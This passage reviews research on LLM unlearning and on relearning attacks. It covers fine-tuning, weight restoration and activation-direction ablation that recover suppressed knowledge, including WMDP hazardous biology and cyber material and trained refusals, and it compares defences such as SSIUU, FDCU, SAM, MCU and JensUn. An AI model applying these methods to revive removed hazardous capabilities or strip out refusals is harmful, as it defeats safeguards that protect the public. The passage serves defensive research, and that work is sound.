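Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, ran a similar test on networks small enough to trace completely. Each network compresses 16 features into four numbers and reconstructs them. The researchers trained 100 networks to stop reporting one feature, while keeping the compression step fixed. They then reset one number, the bias that shifts that feature's output up or down. The networks' score for ranking inputs with the feature above inputs without it rose from 0.505, about chance, to 0.815.

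Another repair made the output larger, but raised it more when the feature was absent than when it was present, and the ranking score fell to 0.159. A switch-off test on a language model would need a similar check, because a model that started answering "Bergen" for everyone's birthplace would appear to have recovered Varga's.

The small networks could do little except hide the feature, because training couldn't change the compression step. When Samanta and colleagues let that step change at the same rate as the rest of the network, resetting the bias recovered nothing, with a ranking score of 0.501. Some information about the feature remained, but only more flexible classifiers could detect it. Most unlearning methods for language models can change every layer, so suppressing intact knowledge is only one possible result.

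### Restoring parts of the original model

The closest test on unlearned language models predates Yang and colleagues' paper. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024), Hong, Zou and colleagues used DPO and GD to make Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B forget ten well-known concepts each. They then restored parts of the original model, usually five layers at a time, without retraining.

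They treat each feed-forward module as a memory. It stores "value vectors", which hold pieces of knowledge, and computes coefficients that determine how strongly to use each one. The score for a restoration is

$$1 - \frac{L_{restored}}{L_{unlearned}},$$

where each $L$ is the average squared difference between that model's word scores and the original model's. A score of 0.8 means that the restoration removed four-fifths of the difference that unlearning had made. It doesn't mean that 80% of the answers came back.

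| Restored part | Score |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 |
| Attention outputs, middle or deeper layers | above 0.3 |
| Coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or higher |
| Attention outputs and coefficients together | above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the value vectors made almost no difference, while restoring the coefficients made the unlearned model behave much like the original. The unlearned model's value vectors therefore still worked, and unlearning had mainly changed how the model used them. Hong and colleagues conclude that the methods leave the stored knowledge in place.

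That conclusion is slightly too strong. The restored coefficients came from the original model as it processed the same question. By the last few layers, the original model may already have computed the answer, so its coefficients could contain it. Copying them would then restore the output even if the unlearned model's earlier layers had lost the fact. Setting suppressing neurons to zero avoids this problem because it copies nothing from the original model into the unlearned one.

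Hong and colleagues trace most of the effect to feed-forward coefficients in the last layers, whereas Yang and colleagues find most of the suppression in attention queries and keys. Both could be right, since a change in attention alters the input to later feed-forward modules. Hong and colleagues also found that restoring attention outputs helped restore the coefficients. But the studies used different models and facts, and neither traced the effect from one part of the model to the other.

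In an informal 2026 experiment, the experimenter removed directions from the activations of models that had unlearned the WMDP biology material. Removing one direction, chosen by comparing the original model with the unlearned one, raised accuracy for several unlearning methods, while removing random directions didn't. Removing the direction associated with refusals recovered nothing in the one model where the experimenter could test it properly. Some of the regained answers came with incoherent or contradictory explanations. A direction spreads across many neurons, so these results are evidence that the knowledge was suppressed, but not that particular neurons suppressed it.

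### Does retraining only weaken the suppression?

According to Yang and colleagues, retraining restores an answer by disrupting the neurons that suppress it. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) were able to observe this process in two-layer networks whose weights they can read directly. The networks learn to recognise several combinations of inputs, each of which stands for a fact. Positive neurons detect the combinations, and negative neurons suppress false detections.

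GA made the networks stop recognising one combination but hardly changed the pattern of weights that encoded it. On a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated, the average change was 0.000 in positive neurons and 0.002 in negative ones. The scale compares only directions, so it would not detect a uniform weakening of the weights. In 46% of the networks, retraining on the other combinations brought recognition of the unlearned one back to 80%.

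Kodama and colleagues then compared the weight changes during retraining with those during unlearning. The weights moved mostly along the same line in both, with a parallel share of at least 0.91 in every condition. For a combination of four inputs, movement in a random direction would have an average parallel share of about 0.42. The positive neurons moved about as much as the negative ones. Retraining seems to have reversed the unlearning throughout the network, rather than disabling only the neurons that suppressed the target.

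This weakens the claim that only suppression is easy to undo. If unlearning slightly weakens the supporting neurons, moving the weights back slightly may restore them just as easily. How far unlearning moved the weights could then matter more than which neurons it affected. Kodama and colleagues trained a network from scratch to imitate the original, using only data without the target. Its encoding was entirely different (a distance of about 1), and it never recovered the missing combination from the others. These are tiny networks that recognise logical patterns, and the researchers leave open whether language models behave the same way.

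Suppression could also work without a separate set of neurons for each fact. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) describes "inhibitors" that may cover one group of facts or several. Retraining on some facts switches off every inhibitor that affects them, so any other facts under a shared inhibitor also return. This would explain why retraining on two or three questions can restore a dozen other answers. Facts with separate inhibitors would stay hidden, as Deeb and Roger warned. Yang and colleagues' measures would tend to overlook separate inhibitors because they average each neuron's influence over the whole forget set, and a neuron that suppresses only one fact out of 33 would have a very small average.

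The stock phrases that *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identified in TOFU answers are another shared target. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a broader effect in ordinary fine-tuning, where learning new facts shifts the model's answers as a group and hides old facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift reverses and the old facts return without further intervention. Other researchers explain relearning by the shape of the loss surface or by minor components of a model's representations, and have built unlearning methods on those ideas.

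## Do methods built to resist retraining pass the tests?

Models unlearned with several newer methods recover far fewer answers than those unlearned with GA or NPO, but the results depend heavily on the strength of the attack. One defence worked well against retraining on 20 texts but gave almost no protection against a long attack by another group.

SSIUU and FDCU are both designed to prevent unlearning from creating new suppression. Sharpness-aware training, minor-component unlearning and JensUn are based on different explanations of relearning.

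### SSIUU: a penalty on growing suppression

SSIUU runs GD with one addition. At each step it calculates an attribution for every weight, and it penalises changes in the negative ones, which belong to weights that make the forgotten answer less likely. Yang and colleagues minimise

$$L_{GD} + \lambda \sum_{i \in I^-}\;\sum_{(x,y)}\left(A_i^{\,t-1} - A_i^{\,t}\right)^2,$$

where $A_i^{\,t}$ is the attribution of weight $i$ at step $t$, $I^-$ is the set of weights whose attribution is currently negative, and the inner sum runs over forget-set examples. The penalty doesn't apply to positive attributions, so GD can still make the answer less likely by reducing its support.

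The attribution here is the weight multiplied by its gradient, which takes less compute than the neuron-by-neuron, token-by-token version that Yang and colleagues used to look for spurious unlearning neurons. It adds about as much compute per step as another gradient calculation, and they warn that this could become a burden for very large models.

In their introduction, they describe the method as holding negative attributions at their original levels. The formula is weaker than that because it compares each step only with the one before. In the Varga example, strengthening the suppression moved one neuron's attribution from −0.05 to −0.98. Before multiplying by λ, the penalty for that change would be 0.86 if it happened in a single step, but only 0.0086 in total if it were spread over 100 equal steps. The penalty therefore slows the growth of suppression but doesn't prevent it. Successive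 steps in the published algorithm also use different batches of forget-set questions, so part of the measured change may come from the questions rather than the weights.

The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. Yang and colleagues tried four values on FaithUn:

| λ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | highly vulnerable to the harmful attack at both attack shares |
| 0.001 | less vulnerable, with other knowledge preserved |
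| 0.01 | less vulnerable, but accuracy on the test set falls |
| 1.0 | accuracy falls even on the retain set used in training |

The usable range is narrow. A value ten times too small leaves the model exposed, and one ten times too large removes knowledge that the model should keep. The chosen values were 0.001 for FaithUn and 0.0001 for TOFU, so a developer with a new forget set would probably have to search for a new value.

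That search included accuracy after the harmful attack, so the FaithUn scores slightly favor SSIUU. The existing methods used settings based on earlier work. SSIUU had the lowest harmful-attack scores on both test sets, but on Llama in FaithUn it beat NPO by less than one question, so a retest by another group would be especially useful.

### FDCU: masks on the updates

That retest comes from a paper proposing a rival method. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, accept Yang and colleagues' explanation of relearning but control the updates directly. (They are not the group that built WMDP.) Their method, FDCU, multiplies each weight's unlearning update by two numbers:

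$$M_1 = \frac{1}{1+\alpha f}, \qquad M_2 = \frac{1}{1+\beta h}.$$

Here $f$ measures how sensitive the model's predictions on the retain set are to that weight, so $M_1$ protects general knowledge. The value of $h$ is 1 if the weight's attribution to the forgotten material is zero or negative, and 0 if it is positive. $M_2$ is meant to stop weights that don't support the answer from becoming suppressors.

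This mask shrinks such updates to 1/21 of their size at β = 20, the setting Li and colleagues use, although they write that it blocks the updates. Suppose the score for "Bergen" has to fall by 4, and training without the mask would change the supporting and suppressing neurons equally. With the mask, about 3.8 of the fall would come from lost support and 0.2 from new suppression.

The effect also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, a common choice, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradients, which would largely cancel a constant reduction in the gradients. The paper doesn't name the optimiser used for FDCU.

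$M_2$ uses only the sign of the attribution, so FDCU avoids one problem with Yang and colleagues' measurements, in which attributions shrink when the model is very confident. But a weight that starts out supporting the answer could still pass through zero and begin to suppress it. Whether the mask would then slow that weight depends on how often the method recalculates the signs.

Li and colleagues compared FDCU with SSIUU, GA, ELM and CIR on WMDP. They retrained each unlearned model on a random 20% of the forget set, which consists of statements about hazardous topics. ELM reweights a model's predictions away from the unwanted subject, then trains the model to match them. CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations) removes from each update the directions that many texts share, so that unlearning changes what is specific to the forget set. The cells show accuracy in per cent before and after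 retraining, and guessing would give 25.

| Method | Qwen2.5-3B, biology | Qwen2.5-3B, cyber | Llama-3-8B, biology | Llama-3-8B, cyber | Qwen3-8B, biology | Qwen3-8B, cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 36.7 → 42.3 | 37.4 → 45.1 | 37.6 → 52.4 | 35.4 → 59.6 | 40.1 → 45.2 | 38.7 → 50.1 |
| ELM | 32.3 → 37.2 | 30.1 → 35.7 | 32.2 → 41.2 | 27.2 → 38.5 | 32.6 → 40.3 | 28.1 → 39.4 |
| SSIUU | 33.4 → 34.2 | 32.3 → 33.4 | 33.5 → 35.2 | 33.2 → 35.6 | 33.9 → 37.2 | 30.2 → 32.4 |
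| CIR | 31.4 → 32.3 | 31.3 → 31.5 | 32.4 → 33.4 | 27.9 → 27.1 | 32.4 → 33.1 | 27.5 → 27.9 |
| FDCU | 30.9 → 31.5 | 29.8 → 31.0 | 31.9 → 32.5 | 27.3 → 27.4 | 31.5 → 32.3 | 27.2 → 27.2 |

SSIUU's scores rose by 0.8 to 3.3 points, while GA's rose by 5.1 to 24.2. This supports Yang and colleagues' claim on new subject matter and two larger models, and it comes from researchers with no obvious reason to favour SSIUU. SSIUU's scores after retraining were still higher than those of CIR and FDCU in every column.

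The evidence that FDCU resists retraining better than CIR is weak. FDCU's final score was lower in five of the six columns, but by at most one point, and CIR's was lower in the sixth. If the test used all of WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, each score has a margin of error of two or three points. FDCU also uses CIR's unlearning loss in this experiment, so much of its resistance may come from that loss rather than from the masks.

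The comparison omits the original models' scores, so readers can't tell what share of the lost knowledge came back. This matters most for GA on Llama, which scored 59.6% on cybersecurity after retraining, well above the 46.6% that Doshi and Stickland measured for the original instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B. Either the two studies scored or selected the questions differently, or the retraining taught the model something new. New learning is possible because Li and colleagues don't say that the tested facts were separate from the retraining statements.

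### Did FDCU face a benign attack?

The abstract of the FDCU paper describes behaviour that returns after "benign fine-tuning", and the paper uses the same phrase for the retraining in a second experiment, where Li and colleagues tried to make models refuse harmful requests. However, their description of the set-up specifies retraining on a subset of the forget set and names no harmless dataset, so both experiments appear to be harmful attacks by the definitions used here. The evidence that SSIUU resists benign retraining therefore comes only from Yang and colleagues' own Alpaca tests, in which most of the older methods did not clearly fail either.

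Only the refusal experiment directly tests $M_2$, the mask against suppressors. With both masks, Qwen2.5-3B refused 91.0% of harmful prompts after unlearning and 88.6% after retraining. Without $M_2$, the rate fell from 90.5% to 81.2%. This is reasonable evidence that the mask makes the training more durable. It is less clear that the mask works by preventing suppression, since the researchers didn't measure suppression with and without it. The refusal score is also crude because it counts any reply containing a listed phrase, such as "However", as a refusal.

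### Sharpness-aware unlearning

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, make no assumption about which neurons do what. They treat the attacker as someone who makes a small change to the weights, and look for weights at which no small change restores the answers:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho}\; L_f(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_r(\theta).$$

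Here $L_f$ is the unlearning loss, which is low when the model fails on the forget set, and $L_r$ is the loss on the retain set. $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the weights, and $\rho$ is the largest change allowed. This λ weights the retain set and is unrelated to the λ in SSIUU.

Finding the worst possible change exactly would be too slow, so the method approximates it with a technique called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step it:

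1. calculates the direction in which the unlearning loss rises fastest,
2. moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in that direction, as an attacker might,
3. calculates the unlearning gradient at that point, and
4. applies this gradient to the weights as they were before the move.

To a first approximation, this is the same as minimising

$$L_f(\theta) + \rho\,\|\nabla L_f(\theta)\|,$$

which penalises places where the loss is steep. The result should be a flat region, where moving the weights a little makes little difference to the forgotten answers.

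Fan and colleagues set ρ to 0.01, which is much less than the distance ordinary retraining moves the weights. By a rough calculation that isn't in the paper, a single early step of Adam at a learning rate of 1e-5 can move the weights of a seven-billion-parameter model by about 0.8, or 80 times ρ. The method therefore gives no guarantee against a real attack, and can help only if the region stays fairly flat well beyond the distance used in training. Increasing ρ is not an easy fix, because on a test with the Harry Potter books, raising it to 0.1 cut the score for knowledge the model should keep from 35.5 to 23.9.

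They tested the method on Zephyr-7B with the WMDP biology questions, retraining on 20 to 60 texts from the forget set and averaging the results over five random selections. They report one minus accuracy, which the table converts to accuracy in per cent. In the table, "general knowledge" is the MMLU score before retraining.

| Method | Unlearned | 20 texts, 1 pass | 20 texts, 3 passes | 60 texts, 1 pass | General knowledge |
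|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26 | 43 | 63 | 63 | 44 |
| NPO with SAM | 26 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 42 |
| GD | 27 | 55 | 64 | 64 | 43 |
| GD with SAM | 28 | 35 | 47 | 56 | 46 |
| RMU | 34 | 61 | 64 | 64 | 57 |
| RMU with SAM | 34 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 57 |

Fan and colleagues describe scores like plain NPO's 63% as nearly back to the level before unlearning. NPO with SAM had recovered very little of its lost accuracy after one pass through 20 texts, but 60 texts brought back most of it, so SAM slowed relearning here without preventing it. SAM made little difference for RMU, which Fan and colleagues attribute to RMU changing only three layers while the attacker can retrain all of them.

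They also tried four other ways of smoothing the loss, such as averaging the weights from several points in training. These helped too, but less than SAM in nearly every attack. In a benign attack with 60 examples of news, arithmetic or film reviews, the NPO model with SAM again recovered less than the one without it, though 60 examples is far fewer than the 1,000 from Alpaca.

A much longer attack by another group removed nearly all the protection SAM gave NPO. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* retrained unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B on four-fifths of the forget set for up to 100 passes and scored them on the remaining fifth. On the cybersecurity questions, where the original model scored 57.6, NPO rose from 23.9 to 57.1 without SAM and from 27.7 to 57.7 with it. On biology, SAM lowered the final score from 66.7 to 61.9, still close to the original model's 64.0. The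 two studies used different models and questions, so the length of the attack may not explain the whole difference. But Fan and colleagues' own table also shows the protection shrinking as retraining increases.

### Unlearning in the minor components

The same paper proposes its own defence, minor-component unlearning (MCU), based on the model's activations. The researchers collected activations on the forget set and ranked the directions in which these activations vary, from most variation (the dominant components) to least (the minor components). GA mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change, but much less of the change in the minor components.

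In a simplified model of training, they derive the share of the change that retraining reverses along component $k$ after $T$ steps:

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that component and $c$ is a constant. Suppose retraining reverses 90% of the change along a dominant component in 10 steps. Along a component with a hundredth of the variance, it would reverse about 2% in the same time and take 1,000 steps to reach 90%. The formula on its own thus predicts delay, and 1,000 steps are within many attackers' means. The paper adds a separate argument that minor components hold details specific to individual texts, so retraining on other texts gives no consistent signal for restoring them.

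MCU removes the average activation and the strongest components from the activations before calculating the unlearning loss:

$$P(h) = h - \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\langle h, v_k\rangle\, v_k,$$

where $h$ is an activation vector, $v_0$ is the direction of the average and the other $v_k$ are the dominant components. The main experiments use $K$ = 8 for biology and 32 for cybersecurity and the Years questions. Unlearning then has to do most of its work in what remains.

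The base method in the table, MLP Breaking, turns the outputs of feed-forward modules away from their original directions. The cells show scores before and after the long attack. A score is the average probability, in percent, that the model gives to the correct option, so a model that gives every option the same probability would score 25.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
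| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| with MCU | 26.0 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 57.5 | 29.0 → 49.5 |
| with CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
| with CIR and SAM | 26.2 → 28.5 | 25.9 → 31.4 | 26.6 → 36.9 |
| with CIR and MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

Most of the resistance comes from CIR. MCU lowered the final scores by only one to four points by itself, and it helped more when added to CIR. When SAM was added to CIR instead, it did better than MCU on cybersecurity and worse on the other two, so SAM has some use even though it did little for NPO.

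Adding MCU to CIR also reduces recovery when the versions compared had similar scores before the attack. On cybersecurity, scores rose from 23.6 to 38.9 with CIR alone and from 23.9 to 32.6 with MCU added. On biology, they rose from 23.2 to 29.6 with CIR alone and from 22.8 to 25.4 with MCU added.

This comparison rests on few questions, though. The datasets contain 203 cybersecurity and 144 biology questions, so a fifth of each is only about 41 and 29. The matched gap is roughly one question on biology and two or three on cybersecurity. It is more convincing that the advantage appears in all three datasets and again, with varying size, on Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B. Removing random or middling components instead of the dominant ones gave about the same final scores as CIR alone, which supports the researchers' explanation of why MCU helps.

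Another attack, adapted to the defence, trains the unlearned model's activations to match the original model's on the retraining facts. Under this attack, GA returned fully to its original level. The version with CIR and MCU reached 28.7 on cybersecurity and 28.0 on biology, compared with 31.6 and 26.4 under the ordinary attack.

Nobody would need this attack in practice, since an attacker with a copy of the original model could ask it the questions directly. It is also a milder stress test than it looks. The attack minimises the squared difference between activations, and most of that difference will usually come from the dominant components, where activations vary most. The attack therefore concentrates on the components that MCU tries to leave alone. Rescaling every component to the same variance first would make the test harder.

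### JensUn: a bounded loss and a long run

JensUn, the method in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains the model to answer "No idea" to forget-set questions and to keep its original predictions on the retain set. DPO also teaches the model to refuse, but in Yang and colleagues' TOFU test the DPO model recovered almost all of the forgotten information. The two methods differ in how strongly the loss changes the model at the start of training.

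JensUn measures the distance between the model's predictions and the target with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which has an upper limit. Let $q$ be the probability that the model currently gives to the next word of the refusal. The total size of the gradient on the model's word scores is

$$q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q},$$

compared with $2(1-q)$ for the more usual Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $q$ is 0.01, these come to about 0.05 and 1.98. The usual loss would therefore change the model abruptly before the retain set could offer any resistance, because the retain loss starts with a gradient of zero. With JensUn the two gradients stay roughly in balance, so unlearning can continue for a long time without wrecking the model.

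The length of training may explain much of the reported robustness. Yang and colleagues stop unlearning as soon as the answers disappear, while the JensUn relearning results come after 400 steps of unlearning. Hu and colleagues had already found that attacks succeed less often after longer unlearning. A fair test of the loss function itself would run every method for as many steps as possible without ruining the model.

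The JensUn researchers retrained their models on separate facts, on the retain set and on part of the forget set, and report little recovery of the other forgotten facts in each case. They also found little recovery after storing the weights at lower numerical precision, which can bring back answers that some other methods had hidden. They score forgetting more strictly than Yang and colleagues do. For their main measure, they ask each question in several paraphrases, with and without other answered questions in front of it, and count the fact as forgotten only if every reply is wrong. A second model judges the replies, so a correct answer in unexpected words still counts. Scoring this way with 15 paraphrases raised the measured forget-set accuracy of some unlearned models by as much as 43 percentage points.

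These are the developers' own results. Neither Li and colleagues nor *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* included JensUn in their comparisons.

### How hard were the attacks?

The attacks differ so much that "robust" has no common meaning across these papers.

| Attack | Retraining data | Training | Tested facts kept separate? | Adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, harmful | 2 to 12 questions | three learning rates, best score kept | yes | no |
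| Yang and colleagues, benign | 1,000 Alpaca examples | three learning rates, best score kept | yes | no |
| Li and colleagues | 20% of the forget set | 3 passes at 1e-5 | not stated | no |
| Fan and colleagues | 20 to 60 forget-set texts, or 60 unrelated examples | 1 to 3 passes | not stated for forget-set texts | no |
| *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* | 80% of the forget set | up to 100 passes, best smoothed score kept | yes | in one of two attacks |

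Two groups other than its inventors attacked CIR, so their attacks can be roughly compared. In Li and colleagues' attack, the cybersecurity score of a Llama-3-8B model treated with CIR went from 27.9 to 27.1. In the long attack, the score of a CIR model based on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 20.2 to 37.2. The models, questions and scoring differ, but a gap this large suggests that Li and colleagues' attack was considerably weaker.

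The attack's settings also suggest that it was weak. Li and colleagues retrained with LoRA, and only on the attention queries and values. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than full training, yet they list only 1e-5. The attack did raise GA by as much as 24 points, but the small gains of SSIUU and FDCU under it are not good evidence that either method would withstand 100 passes over most of the forget set.

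Yang and colleagues' attack searches several learning rates, which the retest apparently didn't, but it is weak in another way because it has only two or three questions to train on at the smaller attack share on FaithUn. An attacker who knew how SSIUU works might also look for the suppression it still permits, but no published test of SSIUU includes such an attack.

### What score would count as removal?

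A model that never knew the facts can score somewhat above 25% after retraining. Deeb and Roger tested a model that had never seen their random birthdays, and it peaked at 31.2%. By that standard, CIR with MCU's scores of 26.4%, 30.9% and 31.6% are about what a model without the knowledge would get, and NPO's 57.1% is far higher. The comparison is loose because random birth years are harder to guess than answers about biology, and the two studies score differently.

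For a hazardous subject, the proper reference would be a model pretrained on data with that subject filtered out. None of the WMDP comparisons above includes such a model.

Such a model would help settle whether MCU, SAM and SSIUU remove knowledge or only make it slow to restore. A tester could retrain both it and the defended model on the tested facts themselves and compare their speed, as Mandal and Gottwald did with image generators. If the defended model learned more slowly, unlearning probably left an obstacle that an attacker who trained for longer might get past.
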